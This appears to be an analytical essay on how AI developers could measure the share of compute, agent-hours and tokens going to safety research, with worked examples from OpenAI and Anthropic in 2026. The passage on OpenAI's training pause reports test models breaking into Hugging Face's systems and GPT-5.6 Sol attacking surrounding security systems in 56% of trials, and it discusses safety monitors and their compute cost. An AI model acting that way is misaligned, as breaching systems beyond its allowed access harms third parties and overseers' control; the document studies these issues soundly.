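The timing of safety compute matters for safety as well as for the statistics. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers while a regulator tries to minimize the risk of catastrophe. In the baseline, taking extra safety compute from customers and concentrating it early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions, but they suggest that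 two developers with the same average safety share could face different risks if one used its safety compute earlier.

Gan also distinguishes between safety compute taken from customers and safety compute taken from capabilities research. Only the second kind delays new capabilities, which gives safety researchers more time before each one arrives. The safety share is nearly the same in both cases. If the developer in the example doubles its safety compute to 120 units, the safety share of research compute is 11.3% when the added units come from customers and 12% when they come from capabilities research. Readers could tell the two cases apart from the capabilities total, which stays at 940 units in the first and falls to 880 in the second.

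### Checking a share this small

Dean and Larsen designed their disclosures mainly to verify that a company had cut its capabilities research. In their method, AI systems and people classify the logged jobs, and an outside auditor then verifies the result. They concede that the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even if a company tried hard to cheat.

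An error that size is tolerable for a category as large as capabilities research, which takes 64% of the company's compute in their example, but much less so for safety. If the error is six percentage points of research compute, a developer could report the same 6% as Anthropic while doing no safety research.

Another of their proposals is better suited to small categories. The company would publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects drawn at random from its non-capabilities research, with larger projects more likely to be drawn. If 10% of the compute in that category actually went to capabilities work, the list would include at least one such project about 96% of the time. If only 2% did, the chance would be about 45%. Readers would still have to recognize the project as capabilities work from the company's own description.

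## Compute labelled as safety work during OpenAI's 2026 training pause

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI paused part of its training in response, and for two and a half weeks most of the experiments on its newest model family, Astra, had a safety purpose. If OpenAI had calculated its safety share by labelling each run by purpose, the share would have jumped in those weeks, whether or not anyone did more alignment research.

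OpenAI gave this account on September 6. On July 20, the company shut down the container service it used for training, which gives each job a separate workspace for running code. It later restored the service with many more restrictions. Compute for reinforcement learning (RL) fell sharply while teams adapted their work, and for two weeks OpenAI stopped all RL on the latest models it meant to deploy. Other Astra-class experiments still ran. From July 20 to August 6, OpenAI intended a majority of these, measured by allocated chips, to test safety and security improvements.

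OpenAI imposed more restrictions on August 7, when it could no longer rule out that Astra's hacking ability had reached the "Critical" level in its own rules for dangerous capabilities. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it was pausing all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. The largest RL run, for future versions of Astra, stayed on hold until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3.

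### How a pause raises the share

A hypothetical developer has 1,000 units of research compute a week and uses 400 for a final training run and 60 for safety research. It pauses the final run and puts 100 of the freed units into smaller runs that test new safeguards. The other 300 units either sit idle or go to capabilities work on other models.

| | Existing safety research | Safeguard tests | Capabilities | Total | Share without tests | Share with tests |
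|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pause | 60 | 0 | 940 | 1,000 | 6% | 6% |
| Pause, 300 units idle | 60 | 100 | 540 | 700 | 8.6% | 23% |
| Pause, 300 units moved | 60 | 100 | 840 | 1,000 | 6% | 16% |

The developer could report a safety share of 23% even though existing safety research stays at 60 units throughout. Leaving 300 units of compute idle shrinks the total, which raises the share only from 6% to 8.6%. The rest of the increase comes from labelling the tests as safety work. If the developer finds other uses for the 300 units, the total doesn't shrink and the label accounts for the whole increase.

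The order in which work resumes can also raise the safety share. OpenAI sensibly gave safety and alignment workloads priority in moving to its new secure environments, while a significant number of other Astra workloads waited. If a developer stops all work and then restarts its 60 units of safety research with only 140 units of other work, its safety share that week is 30%, even though it is doing the same amount of safety research as before.

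OpenAI may also have expanded its alignment research during the pause. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had shifted resources toward safety. According to The Deep View's *OpenAI slows the frontier to regain control*, Altman told Heath that a significant amount of compute and a significant number of researchers had moved to alignment research and monitoring systems. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said of Astra that "so much of the compute goes into safety and alignment." None of these accounts gives an amount of compute or separates alignment research from monitoring. Brockman also said that OpenAI had assigned 25% of its production engineers to securing its own systems, but this figure measures headcount and mostly concerns ordinary computer security.

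### Safety research or a cost of training Astra

Testing safeguards is arguably safety work, because a monitor isn't worth much until it has been tried on a real training run. OpenAI's new system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Small tests can't fully show whether such a system works at the speed and scale of frontier training. What OpenAI learns from larger tests should also be useful for later models.

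After the incident, the company also did some work that was clearly safety research. It built a test of whether a model facing a very difficult task would try to attack the surrounding security systems instead. OpenAI reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 56% of trials without its usual safeguards, and Astra in none. The pause doesn't fully explain Astra's result, since OpenAI attributes the model's better alignment to several long-running projects. But the test is new, and other developers could learn from it.

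On the other hand, OpenAI needed stronger safeguards to finish and sell Astra. *Path to Astra* says they were required during development and before release, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says it strengthened its protections because the model had reached the Critical threshold. Under OpenAI's rules, a team that cared only about selling Astra would have needed much of the same testing. On this view, the tests count as part of training Astra, just as crash tests count as part of developing a car.

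Some of the work was also under way before the incident. Brockman said that early in the year OpenAI had put some of its best engineers on a more secure sandbox, a closed environment for running a model's code. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically," according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Reporting such work as an increase in safety research would be relabelling if the developer had already planned and budgeted for it as part of its main program.

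The compute used to run monitoring is just as hard to classify. Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, calls it a "compute tax," which suggests it is training overhead. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the cost reflects internal research and that customers won't pay for it. That would put monitoring in the denominator of a safety share, but it doesn't settle whether monitoring also belongs in the numerator.

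At OpenAI, Brockman said that safety, security and alignment were becoming "almost the bottleneck to development." Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, expects in *An Alien Mind* that confidence in monitoring will limit general progress in AI more and more often. If they are right, even a company that cared only about capabilities would spend more on safeguards, because that would be the quickest way to train its next model. A rising safety share would then be poor evidence that the company had changed its priorities.

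This is a reason to be careful about inferring motives from the share, but it doesn't make the safety work less real. A method for catching a misbehaving model is just as useful if the company developed it to meet a release date. Motives are also hard to audit. A log can record who started a job, which model it trained and how many chips it used, but the only record of the job's purpose is what somebody wrote down. *What just happened?*, an essay on the alignment community, argues that advancing alignment is hard to distinguish from aims such as "buying more time for alignment work later," which leaves room for deception.

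Someone labelling compute honestly can still mislabel a run that has two purposes. Pachocki describes progress on alignment and monitoring as "very intertwined with general AI progress." One of his examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers and was key to the early AI assistants. An Astra run inside a new sandbox could combine safety work and general progress more directly, because it tests the sandbox while it trains Astra.

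One way to handle such a run is to count only what the safeguards add. Suppose a training run uses 100 units of inference and monitoring adds 20, in line with OpenAI's estimate of the overhead. A label based on purpose could put all 120 units under safety, while counting only the added inference would put 20 there. The larger figure is reasonable if the developer ran the job only as a test and discarded the resulting model. If the developer kept training that model and released it, the smaller figure is much more accurate. An auditor could check the logs to see whether later runs started from the same model. This rule is imperfect because a discarded run can still teach researchers how to make the next model more capable, but it relies less on stated intentions.

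### Where the restricted compute went

The August 7 restrictions reduced total compute much less than they reduced compute for Astra. OpenAI reports that the number of chips allocated to Astra-class RL fell by a further 59.2% in the following week. The number allocated to other model classes rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

These three percentages determine the relative sizes of the allocations. If the Astra-class allocation was 100 units before the restrictions, it fell by 59.2 units, and the other classes gained 85% of that, or about 50.3 units. That gain was a 17.2% increase, so the other classes started with 50.3 ÷ 0.172, or about 293 units.

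| | Before August 7 | The following week | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class | 100 | 41 | −59% |
| Other classes | 293 | 343 | +17% |
| All analyzed RL | 393 | 384 | −2% |

The other classes were therefore about three times as large as Astra initially, and the total fell by only about 2.3%. Anyone who saw only the Astra figure could have thought that OpenAI had cut its RL training by more than half. But the July restrictions had already reduced the starting level, so the 2.3% doesn't measure the effect of the whole pause.

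OpenAI considers the pattern consistent with substitution, in which researchers who couldn't use chips for Astra used them for other models, and says this fits anecdotal reports from its staff. Substitution is the most likely explanation, but the 85% is an uncertain measure of it. It could be too high, because teams were still recovering from the July shutdown and some of the increase in other classes might have happened without the new restrictions. It could also be too low, because the figures cover only the RL workloads that OpenAI analyzed. Chips that moved from Astra to other kinds of research, to serving customers, or to running research agents, whose work OpenAI reports separately in agent-workdays and tokens, would look like a reduction. The figures also count chips reserved, which doesn't show how heavily the chips were used.

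If compute moves this easily, restricting one model may do little to slow a company's overall capabilities research. OpenAI makes a similar point, writing that compute under new controls "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses," and that discussions about the pace of AI should consider what those uses are. A company could report that its most advanced model was being used mainly for safety tests while it moved nearly all the displaced work to its other models.

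The same figures show why a safety share should be reported with its total. OpenAI hasn't said how much of the Astra work after August 7 was for safety, so suppose that safeguard tests took 60 of the 100 Astra-class units before that date and, because safety workloads had priority, all 41 units afterward. Safety's share of Astra-class compute would have risen from 60% to 100%, although the compute for safety tests had fallen by about a third. If there was no safety work in the other classes, safety's share of all the analyzed RL would have fallen from 15% to 11%. A company could therefore truthfully announce that all of its Astra training compute now went to safety, even though it was doing less safety testing than before.

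OpenAI's "majority" has the same limitation. If it held in the week before August 7, when Astra had about a quarter of the analyzed RL compute, safety tests on Astra took between 13% and 25% of all the analyzed RL compute. This range isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's 6%, which is a share of all research compute. As a share of OpenAI's research compute, the range would be 6% to 13% if the analyzed RL was half of the total, and 3% to 5% if it was a fifth. OpenAI hasn't published that fraction, or the number of chips behind any of the percentages.

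## Agent-workdays at OpenAI and concurrent agents at Anthropic

OpenAI calculated its mid-August 2026 figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday by adding up the running time of its research organization's agents and converting the total into eight-hour days. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this comes to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, or about one agent running around the clock. The ratio was below one before June, so it at least tripled over the summer. The agent total covers most, but not all, of the organization's agent use, and the research organization includes managers and people who build infrastructure.

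OpenAI also tracks how many researchers run four or more agents at once, and that number is rising too. The count uses each researcher's peak for the day and includes subagents, which are agents that another agent started. A researcher whose only agent launches three subagents for five minutes would therefore count the same as one who keeps a dozen agents busy all day.

Anthropic published a count of concurrent agents. In August, about 30,000 were doing research and engineering there at once, according to the Chinese journalist 杨 in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*.

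Neither company broke these figures down into safety and other work. Anthropic gave safety shares only for compute. One of them is the disputed 12%, which 杨 reports as safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven work. If that reading is correct, 12% is the closest published figure to a safety share of agent labor. It could still be far from safety's share of agent-hours, since some agents use much more compute per hour than others.

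### Why the companies' ratios aren't comparable

Anthropic's study *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive agents, which employees start and direct themselves, were working six hours for every hour employees worked. In the research organization the ratio was 19, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. Taken at face value, that is about six times OpenAI's 3.1.

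Much of the gap could come from the counting rules. The Anthropic study assumes each employee works 40 hours a week, counts subagents, and leaves out waits of more than 30 minutes. It also leaves out autonomous agents, which run without an employee directing them, so a full count would be higher than 19. OpenAI hasn't said whether waiting counts toward its 3.1. eWeek reports that the 3.1 includes subagents, but in its post OpenAI says this only about the measure of researchers running four or more agents.

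Anthropic's own figures also use different counting rules. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, writes that agents' hours first passed human hours in March and reached six to one by August. Only the March figure includes autonomous agents, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, so the ratio actually rose more than sixfold.

A safety share avoids some of these problems, because a company can apply the same rules to safety and to everything else. But work that the rules leave out can still distort the share. Suppose a company counts only interactive agents, and safety accounts for 100 of 1,000 hours. If the capabilities teams then move half of their 900 hours to autonomous agents, safety's share rises from 10% to 18%, although everyone is still doing the same research.

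### Adding agents' hours to people's

A developer could calculate one safety share for all its research labor by adding human hours and agent-hours together. As a made-up example, suppose that 10% of the staff in OpenAI's research organization worked on safety and used 20% of the agent-hours. For every human workday, safety would have 0.1 days of human labor and 0.62 days of agent labor (20% of 3.1). Its share would be 0.72 of 4.1 total days, or 18%.

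If the same safety staff used only 5% of the agent-hours, they would have 0.1 human days and 0.155 agent days, or 6% of the total. The more agents a company runs, the less its headcount matters to the combined share:

| Agent-hours per human hour | Safety uses 20% of agent-hours | Safety uses 5% of agent-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 7.5% |
| 3.1 | 18% | 6% |
| 19 | 19.5% | 5% |

The sum counts an agent-hour as equal to a human hour, which is hard to defend. OpenAI found that over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was still a minimal part of its agents' work. If an agent-hour is worth a tenth of a human hour, the 18% in the first example falls to 12%. Nobody knows the right conversion rate, and it probably differs between safety and capabilities work, so a developer would do better to publish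 the human and agent shares separately.

### A snapshot and a total

Anthropic's figure of 30,000 is the number of agents running at a single moment, whereas agent-hours accumulate over time. The average number of agents running multiplied by the length of the period in hours gives the total agent-hours. For example, 30,000 agents would log about 5 million agent-hours if they ran nonstop for a week, or 1.2 million if they ran only during a 40-hour working week.

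By Anthropic's own figures, someone who knew only how many agents were running at once could easily be wrong about total agent-hours by a factor of four. The company had more than 3,500 employees in October, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. If each worked 40 hours and directed six agent-hours for every hour worked, they would direct about 840,000 agent-hours a week. That would take an average of 5,000 agents running day and night, or 21,000 running only in working hours. Either average is compatible with 30,000 agents at once, because the 30,000 could include autonomous agents or come from a busy time of day.

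The error in the safety share can be even larger. Suppose the safety team runs 1,000 agents during a 40-hour working week, while the capabilities teams run 9,000 around the clock. The safety team has 10% of the running agents at noon on a Tuesday and none at midnight. Over the week, it uses 40,000 of about 1.55 million agent-hours, or 2.6%. A developer that counted agents at noon would report a safety share almost four times as high as the share measured in agent-hours.

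Averaging many snapshots over the week would fix this, but the average is just agent-hours divided by the length of the week. A count of instances is useful for other purposes, such as planning how many agents a monitoring system has to watch at once. For measuring how research effort is divided, its only advantage over agent-hours is that it's easier to collect.

### What an agent-hour leaves out

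The length of an agent's session can overstate how much work the agent did. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that agents in Anthropic's interactive sessions spent about 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a person, so counting all elapsed time would give about five hours for every hour of work.

Agents also wait for experiments. Monitoring experiments is one of the uses of agents that grew most noticeably at OpenAI between January and August. An agent watching a ten-hour training run may need only a few minutes to check it, but the agent's running time could be the full ten hours.

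This kind of waiting can lower the safety share as well as raise it. Suppose that safety agents work for 100 hours and wait for 20, while capabilities agents, which run longer experiments, work for 900 hours and wait for 900. Safety has 10% of the working time but only 6% of the running time, which includes waiting. The safety team could raise its share of running time to 10% by leaving its agents waiting for another 80 hours. Few other ways of padding the share would use less compute, because a waiting agent uses almost none.

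Anthropic's exclusion of long waits is sensible, but a team that wanted to inflate its hours could get around it. If waits of less than 30 minutes count, an agent that checks its experiment every 25 minutes can log hours all night. A stricter rule would count only the time when a model is generating text or a tool is running, though a tool can run for hours without the agent doing anything.

A long wait isn't necessarily wasteful. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, observes that the Anthropic study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. It may not matter much. A person's time is scarcer than an agent's, so a team can reasonably start more agents than it can attend to and let some wait. The waiting is a problem only when someone uses the agents' running time to measure research.

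Using a slower model increases agent-hours but not necessarily compute. If the safety team uses a small model that needs three hours for a job and everyone else uses a large one that needs one, a safety share of agent-hours that would otherwise be 10% becomes 25%. Safety's share of compute could still fall, because the small model might use less compute in three hours than the large one does in one. Spending on tokens, which OpenAI also reports per researcher, would reflect some of this difference because larger models usually cost more to run.

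Splitting a job among subagents adds few agent-hours but many instances. Suppose an agent divides a ten-hour job evenly among ten subagents and waits an hour for them to finish. Together they log 11 agent-hours instead of 10, but the number of running instances rises from one to 11. A safety team that changed its software to divide jobs this way could greatly raise its share of instances while doing the same work. If the company counted subagents for some teams and not for others, even the share of agent-hours would be misleading.

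Abandoned runs count as much as successful ones. Some should count, since learning that an idea doesn't work is part of research, but others fail because the agent misunderstood the task. Suppose each attempt takes an hour, and safety agents succeed half the time while other agents succeed 80% of the time. Each finished safety task then takes an average of two agent-hours, and each other finished task takes 1.25. If a tenth of the finished tasks are safety tasks, safety accounts for 15% of the agent-hours. Less reliable safety agents would raise that share if the safety team kept retrying until it had finished the same tasks.

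Even successful runs may produce more than people can use. Hochstein cites the study's estimate that reading one week of agents' output would take a person in engineering or research 424 hours, which is more than ten 40-hour weeks. Leaving most of it unread may be acceptable for code that automatic tests can check. It's more of a problem for safety research, where the result is often an argument about why a model behaves as it does, and someone has to judge whether the argument is right.

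### Diminishing returns to parallel research

Even if every agent is working, twice as many agents may not do twice as much research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives two reasons why additional researchers bring diminishing returns. Researchers may duplicate each other's work, and the most valuable work may be hard to divide into parallel tasks.

Economists who study growth represent this by raising the amount of research labor to a power, λ (lambda), which is usually at most one. Applied to agents, the simplest version is

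effective labor = (number of instances)^λ.

If λ is 1, agents lose nothing by working in parallel. If λ is 0.5, four agents do twice as much as one, and nine agents, the number in an alignment experiment at Anthropic, do three times as much as one. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this loss a potential "parallelization penalty."

The penalty is larger for the larger group, so it raises the safety share when safety is the smaller field. Suppose 1,000 instances, or 10% of the total, work on safety and 9,000 work on other research. With λ at 0.5, safety has √1,000, or about 31.6, units of effective labor, and other research has √9,000, or about 94.9. Safety's share of effective labor is 31.6 out of 126.5, or 25%. With λ at 0.7, it would be 18%.

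This means that the capabilities teams are wasting more of their labor on duplication, not that the safety team is getting more done than its size suggests. Duplication also makes additional safety agents less valuable than a raw count suggests. If the safety team doubles its instances to 2,000, its share of instances rises from 10% to 18%, an increase of about 80%, but its effective labor rises by only 41%.

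*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models AI systems improving their successors, adds human labor to AI labor before raising the total to the power λ. In the earlier example, safety had 0.72 of OpenAI's 4.1 days of combined labor. With λ at 0.5, its share of effective labor would be 32% instead of 18%. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* instead applies the penalty to labor and research compute together, so a safety team that doubled both its agents and its chips would get less than twice the research.

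The 25% depends on treating safety and capabilities as separate fields that don't share results. If they shared everything, all 10,000 agents would belong to one pool, and agents in each field would also duplicate work done in the other. The pool would have 100 units of effective labor, and safety's natural share would again be 10%, because it supplied a tenth of the agents. Real research is somewhere in between, because a better tool for finding bugs helps both fields, while a test for deception may help only one.

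The number of fields affects safety's share as much as the boundary between them does. Capabilities research covers many subjects, and someone improving chip efficiency is unlikely to duplicate the work of someone collecting training data. If the 9,000 agents worked in nine independent fields of 1,000 each, every field would have 31.6 units of effective labor and safety's share would be 10%. A developer could use the same reasoning to inflate safety's share. Dividing safety's 1,000 agents into ten supposedly independent fields of 100 would give ten units per field, or 100 in all. If capabilities still counted as a single field, safety's share would rise from 25% to 51% without any agent changing what it does.

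### What estimates of the power exist

The choice of 0.5 is for illustration. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls λ difficult to estimate for the whole economy, because the losses from crowding are hard to tell apart from another source of diminishing returns. As technology advances, new ideas become harder to find, even for a single researcher working alone. The standard model represents this with a second number, β (beta), and in the long run it gives

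growth of technology = λ × growth in research labor ÷ β.

An economist who observes both growth rates can calculate the ratio λ/β but not λ itself, so economists usually assume a value for λ or β. The paper cites an estimate of 3.1 for β in the economy from 1930 to 2015, which assumes that λ is 1. This figure is unrelated to OpenAI's 3.1. If λ were 0.5, a β of 1.55 would fit the same growth rates equally well. The historical record is therefore consistent with either no parallelization penalty or a severe one.

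According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Bloom and colleagues also use the ratio in their 2020 comparison of research productivity across many fields. Economists have had less need to separate the ratio's parts because the ratio determines whether progress speeds up or slows down over time. But calculating a safety share at one moment requires λ alone. The 2025 paper also notes that good estimates of the returns to research effort are hard to obtain for frontier AI, where they would be most useful for this calculation.

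A related quantity is how much faster researchers would have to work to double the overall pace of AI progress. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a blog post about Anthropic's claims for one of its models, the author guesses five times as fast, and understands a model from the AI Futures Project to require about eight times. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it was seeing. The author is very skeptical of that estimate and expects a fortyfold speedup to do much more than double progress.

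A doubling from five times the speed corresponds to a power of 0.43, and a doubling from eight times the speed corresponds to 0.33. Because these powers also reflect the shortage of compute and other bottlenecks that faster work can't remove, they aren't estimates of λ, but they suggest an upper limit on the power for additional copies of an agent. Copies face the same bottlenecks as a faster agent and may also duplicate each other's work, so multiplying the copies should help no more than multiplying the speed. If the author's guess is right and compute doesn't increase, the power for additional copies is 0.43 or less.

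Counting agent-hours gets this comparison backwards. Suppose one safety team replaces its agent with one that works four times as fast, while another runs four copies of the old agent. In an hour, the first team logs one agent-hour and the second logs four. If λ is 0.5 and compute is not a constraint, the first team does four times as much research as before, and the second does twice as much.

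## Tokens and spending on tokens at OpenAI

A token count doesn't grow while an agent waits for a person or an experiment, so it avoids one of the largest errors in agent-hours. Tokens are also simple to count at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), 99.8% of the company's weekly output tokens now come from agentic work in one product, its coding agent Codex.

OpenAI reports its researchers' inference use in dollars, valued at the API prices that outside developers pay to run its models. In mid-August 2026, the median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of inference a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

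The median was $14 in late March, according to the investor Tunguz, and $162 in July, according to IT之家's *一天烧7000美元！OpenAI研究员疯狂用AI写代码* (2026). By October it had reached $2,400, according to OpenAI's November update, reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Udinmwen reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that some researchers were using as much as $23,000 a day. Emberson fits a trend to the same kind of data in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

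With growth this fast, a short delay in adopting new tools makes a big difference to the safety share. If a tenth of the researchers work on safety and they are one month behind everyone else, each spends half as much on tokens as a colleague elsewhere, so safety's share of spending is 5.3% instead of 10%.

A median is also a poor guide to the total, which is needed to calculate a safety share. Suppose that 90 of 100 researchers each use $600 of tokens a day, the other ten each use $7,000, and ten of the 100 work on safety. Safety's share of the spending is 4.8% if its team includes none of the heavy users, 10% if it includes one, and 15% if it includes two. Moving one heavy user between teams could therefore change the share more than a year of hiring would.

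Spending also grew faster than running time. Between mid-August and October, the median researcher's spending quadrupled, while average agent time rose from 3.1 to 5.7 workdays. Comparing a median with an average is rough, but it suggests an agent-hour in October used considerably more inference than one in August. More expensive models, faster processing or less waiting could each explain this.

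### What a token count includes

Input tokens are the text a model reads, such as instructions, files and the results of earlier steps. Output tokens are the text it writes. They usually include the hidden reasoning a model writes before its answer, which users pay for but mostly can't see. Failed attempts and retries also count.

Most of an agent's tokens can come from rereading, because the agent typically sends the model the whole session so far at each step. If a session has 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, it ends with 100,000 tokens of text, but the model has processed 2.55 million. Splitting the job into two separate sessions of 25 steps would cut that to 1.3 million. Developers reduce the cost of rereading by caching, which means storing the model's processing of earlier text for reuse, and they usually charge less for cached input. A company that counts cached text at full weight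 could report about 25 times as many tokens for the 50-step session as one that counts each piece of text once.

Whether input tokens count affects the safety share because some safety work involves a lot of reading. An agent looking for signs of deception might read thousands of pages of another model's transcripts and write one paragraph. If safety agents read 50 million tokens and write 1 million, while all other agents read 200 million and write 19 million, safety accounts for 19% of all tokens but 5% of output tokens.

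Token counts can also fall when research improves. In *Building abundant intelligence*, OpenAI's Sarah Friar describes changes to how GPT-5.6 Sol retained its reasoning and managed its context. The model's score on ARC-AGI-3, a public set of reasoning puzzles, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while it used one-sixth as many output tokens. If a safety team with 10% of the output tokens made the same cut and nobody else did, its share would drop to 1.8%, even if its results improved.

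### How tokens and dollars diverge

On July 30, 2026, OpenAI cut the prices of GPT-5.6 Terra and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. Terra now costs $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, and Luna costs a tenth as much.

Suppose a research job on Terra takes 1 million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens, with no discount for caching. It costs $2 for the input and $1.20 for the output. A developer runs 1,000 such jobs, 100 of them for safety, and only the safety team changes how it works:

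| Safety team's method | Tokens per safety job | Cost per safety job | Safety share of tokens | Safety share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra, as everyone else | 1.1 million | $3.20 | 10% | 10% |
| Terra with longer reasoning (three times the output) | 1.3 million | $5.60 | 12% | 16% |
| Luna, succeeding at once | 1.1 million | $0.32 | 10% | 1.1% |
| Luna, succeeding on the third attempt | 3.3 million | $0.96 | 25% | 3.2% |

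The safety team finishes the same 100 jobs in every row. If it uses a cheap model that needs three attempts per job, it could truthfully report its share as either 25% of tokens or 3.2% of spending. Longer reasoning raises spending more than token count because output tokens are a small part of the total but cost six times as much as input tokens.

A price cut changes spending without changing the number of tokens used. Before the July cut, which was 80% for Luna and 20% for Terra, the same job cost $1.60 on Luna and $4.00 on Terra. If the safety team was using Luna and succeeding on the first attempt, its share of spending would have fallen overnight from 4.3% to 1.1%, even though every agent was doing the same work as before.

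A developer could avoid this jump by valuing every period's tokens at one fixed set of prices, as economists do to remove inflation from national income, but it would still have to choose which prices to use. This team's figure is 4.3% at July's old prices and 1.1% at the new ones, and neither is the true figure.

Paying for speed makes the units diverge further. OpenAI sells a fast mode for GPT-5.6 Sol that runs up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. If a safety team with a tenth of all use switched to it and nobody else did, its share of tokens would stay at 10%, but its share of spending would rise to 18% and its share of agent-hours could fall to about 4%.

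### API prices and internal costs

IT之家 notes that the $600 and $7,000 are theoretical market costs and that OpenAI didn't necessarily pay those amounts. OpenAI's own cost is what it spends on chips, electricity and everything else needed to run the models, which outsiders can only estimate. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, 2026) estimates a range for GPT-5's running costs from reported figures, leaks and Altman's public remarks.

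OpenAI's internal cost of tokens can also change while the list price stays the same. Friar writes that engineers used GPT-5.6 Sol to help optimize OpenAI's serving software, which cut the cost of serving its models by 20%. If a researcher used $600 of tokens a day at list prices both before and after that change, serving those tokens would have cost OpenAI 20% less afterward.

Markups probably differ between models, so they would not cancel out of a safety share as a uniform markup would. Running Luna, for instance, probably did not become 80% cheaper on the day its price fell. Suppose that in the example, running Terra costs 50% of its list price and running Luna costs 90%. The team that succeeds at once on Luna then accounts for 2.0% of internal cost, compared with 1.1% of spending at list prices. An unreleased model has no list price, so the developer has to make one up.

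Internal cost is closer to compute than API prices are, and it's the better measure of what a company gives up for safety. API prices are easier for outsiders to check because they are public. The most useful record for an auditor would be the number of tokens of each type for each model, which the auditor could use to calculate spending by either measure.

### Sorting tokens by the work they do

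OpenAI has already sorted its agents' tokens, though not into safety and other work. It used a list of research tasks from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a database that describes the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs, and economists use it to study automation. Its tasks are too broad to describe work inside an AI company, so Epoch AI wrote more than sixty of its own and grouped them into six categories:

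- Decide what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
- Design research ideas and engineering specifications.
- Build code and datasets.
- Run training, tests and hardware.
- Analyze experiments, models and outside work.
- Communicate findings and decisions.

Epoch AI suggested using the list to classify a developer's internal logs, and OpenAI did so. Between January and August, token use by OpenAI's agents grew in every category. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and technical help grew notably after that. High-level planning remained a very small fraction of output tokens.

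Some independent evidence supports the growth in technical help. Daily posts in one of OpenAI's main channels for asking colleagues for technical support fell by more than half after January. Researchers apparently took many of those questions to agents instead.

The small fraction of tokens spent on planning is harder to interpret. It fits the other evidence that people still set the direction of research, but it would be small even if agents did all the planning. A decision to abandon one experiment and scale up another takes a sentence, while carrying it out can take millions of tokens of code.

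Epoch AI's six categories can't separate safety from capabilities research, because work in both fields falls into all six. The code for an experiment on deception can look much like the code for an experiment on mathematics. A classifier would have to sort each session again by purpose, which would often require information about the session's project.

Epoch AI had a similar problem when it considered organizing the tasks by stage of model development. Writing experiment code would have appeared under several stages, and some tasks wouldn't have fit under any. Epoch AI still wants to make the categories overlap less and cover more of the work.

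An AI classifier can read far more sessions than people can, and OpenAI has used one to study how its staff and customers work. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues analyzed Codex sessions with an automated pipeline that protected users' privacy. They also used a classifier to estimate how long each task would take a person. Vaughan (2026), who writes about Codex, treats the paper's percentages as directional and notes that it doesn't report how accurate that classifier is.

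Even a fairly accurate classifier can badly overstate a small category. Suppose that 6% of tokens are really for safety, and that the classifier correctly identifies 90% of those but also labels 5% of the other tokens as safety. The reported share is

0.90 × 6% + 0.05 × 94% = 10.1%.

Nearly half of the tokens labeled as safety are something else. These errors also make changes in the true share look smaller than they are. If the true share fell by half, to 3%, the reported share would fall only to 7.6%.

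A developer that knew the error rates could correct for them:

true share = (reported share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate).

With the figures above, this gives (10.1% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%), or 6%. But if the developer believed its false-positive rate was 3%, it would calculate 8.2%. To find the rates, people who know the projects would have to label a random sample of sessions by hand, and repeat this as the work changed.

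The safety share also depends on how a developer counts sessions whose purpose is unclear. OpenAI left sessions with uncertain outcomes out of its success rates, which is sensible for measuring success. But if 6 of every 100 tokens were clearly for safety, 54 were clearly for other work and 40 were unclear, leaving out the unclear tokens would raise the safety share from 6% to 10%. Many of those tokens would probably have been used for shared infrastructure, which belongs in the total.

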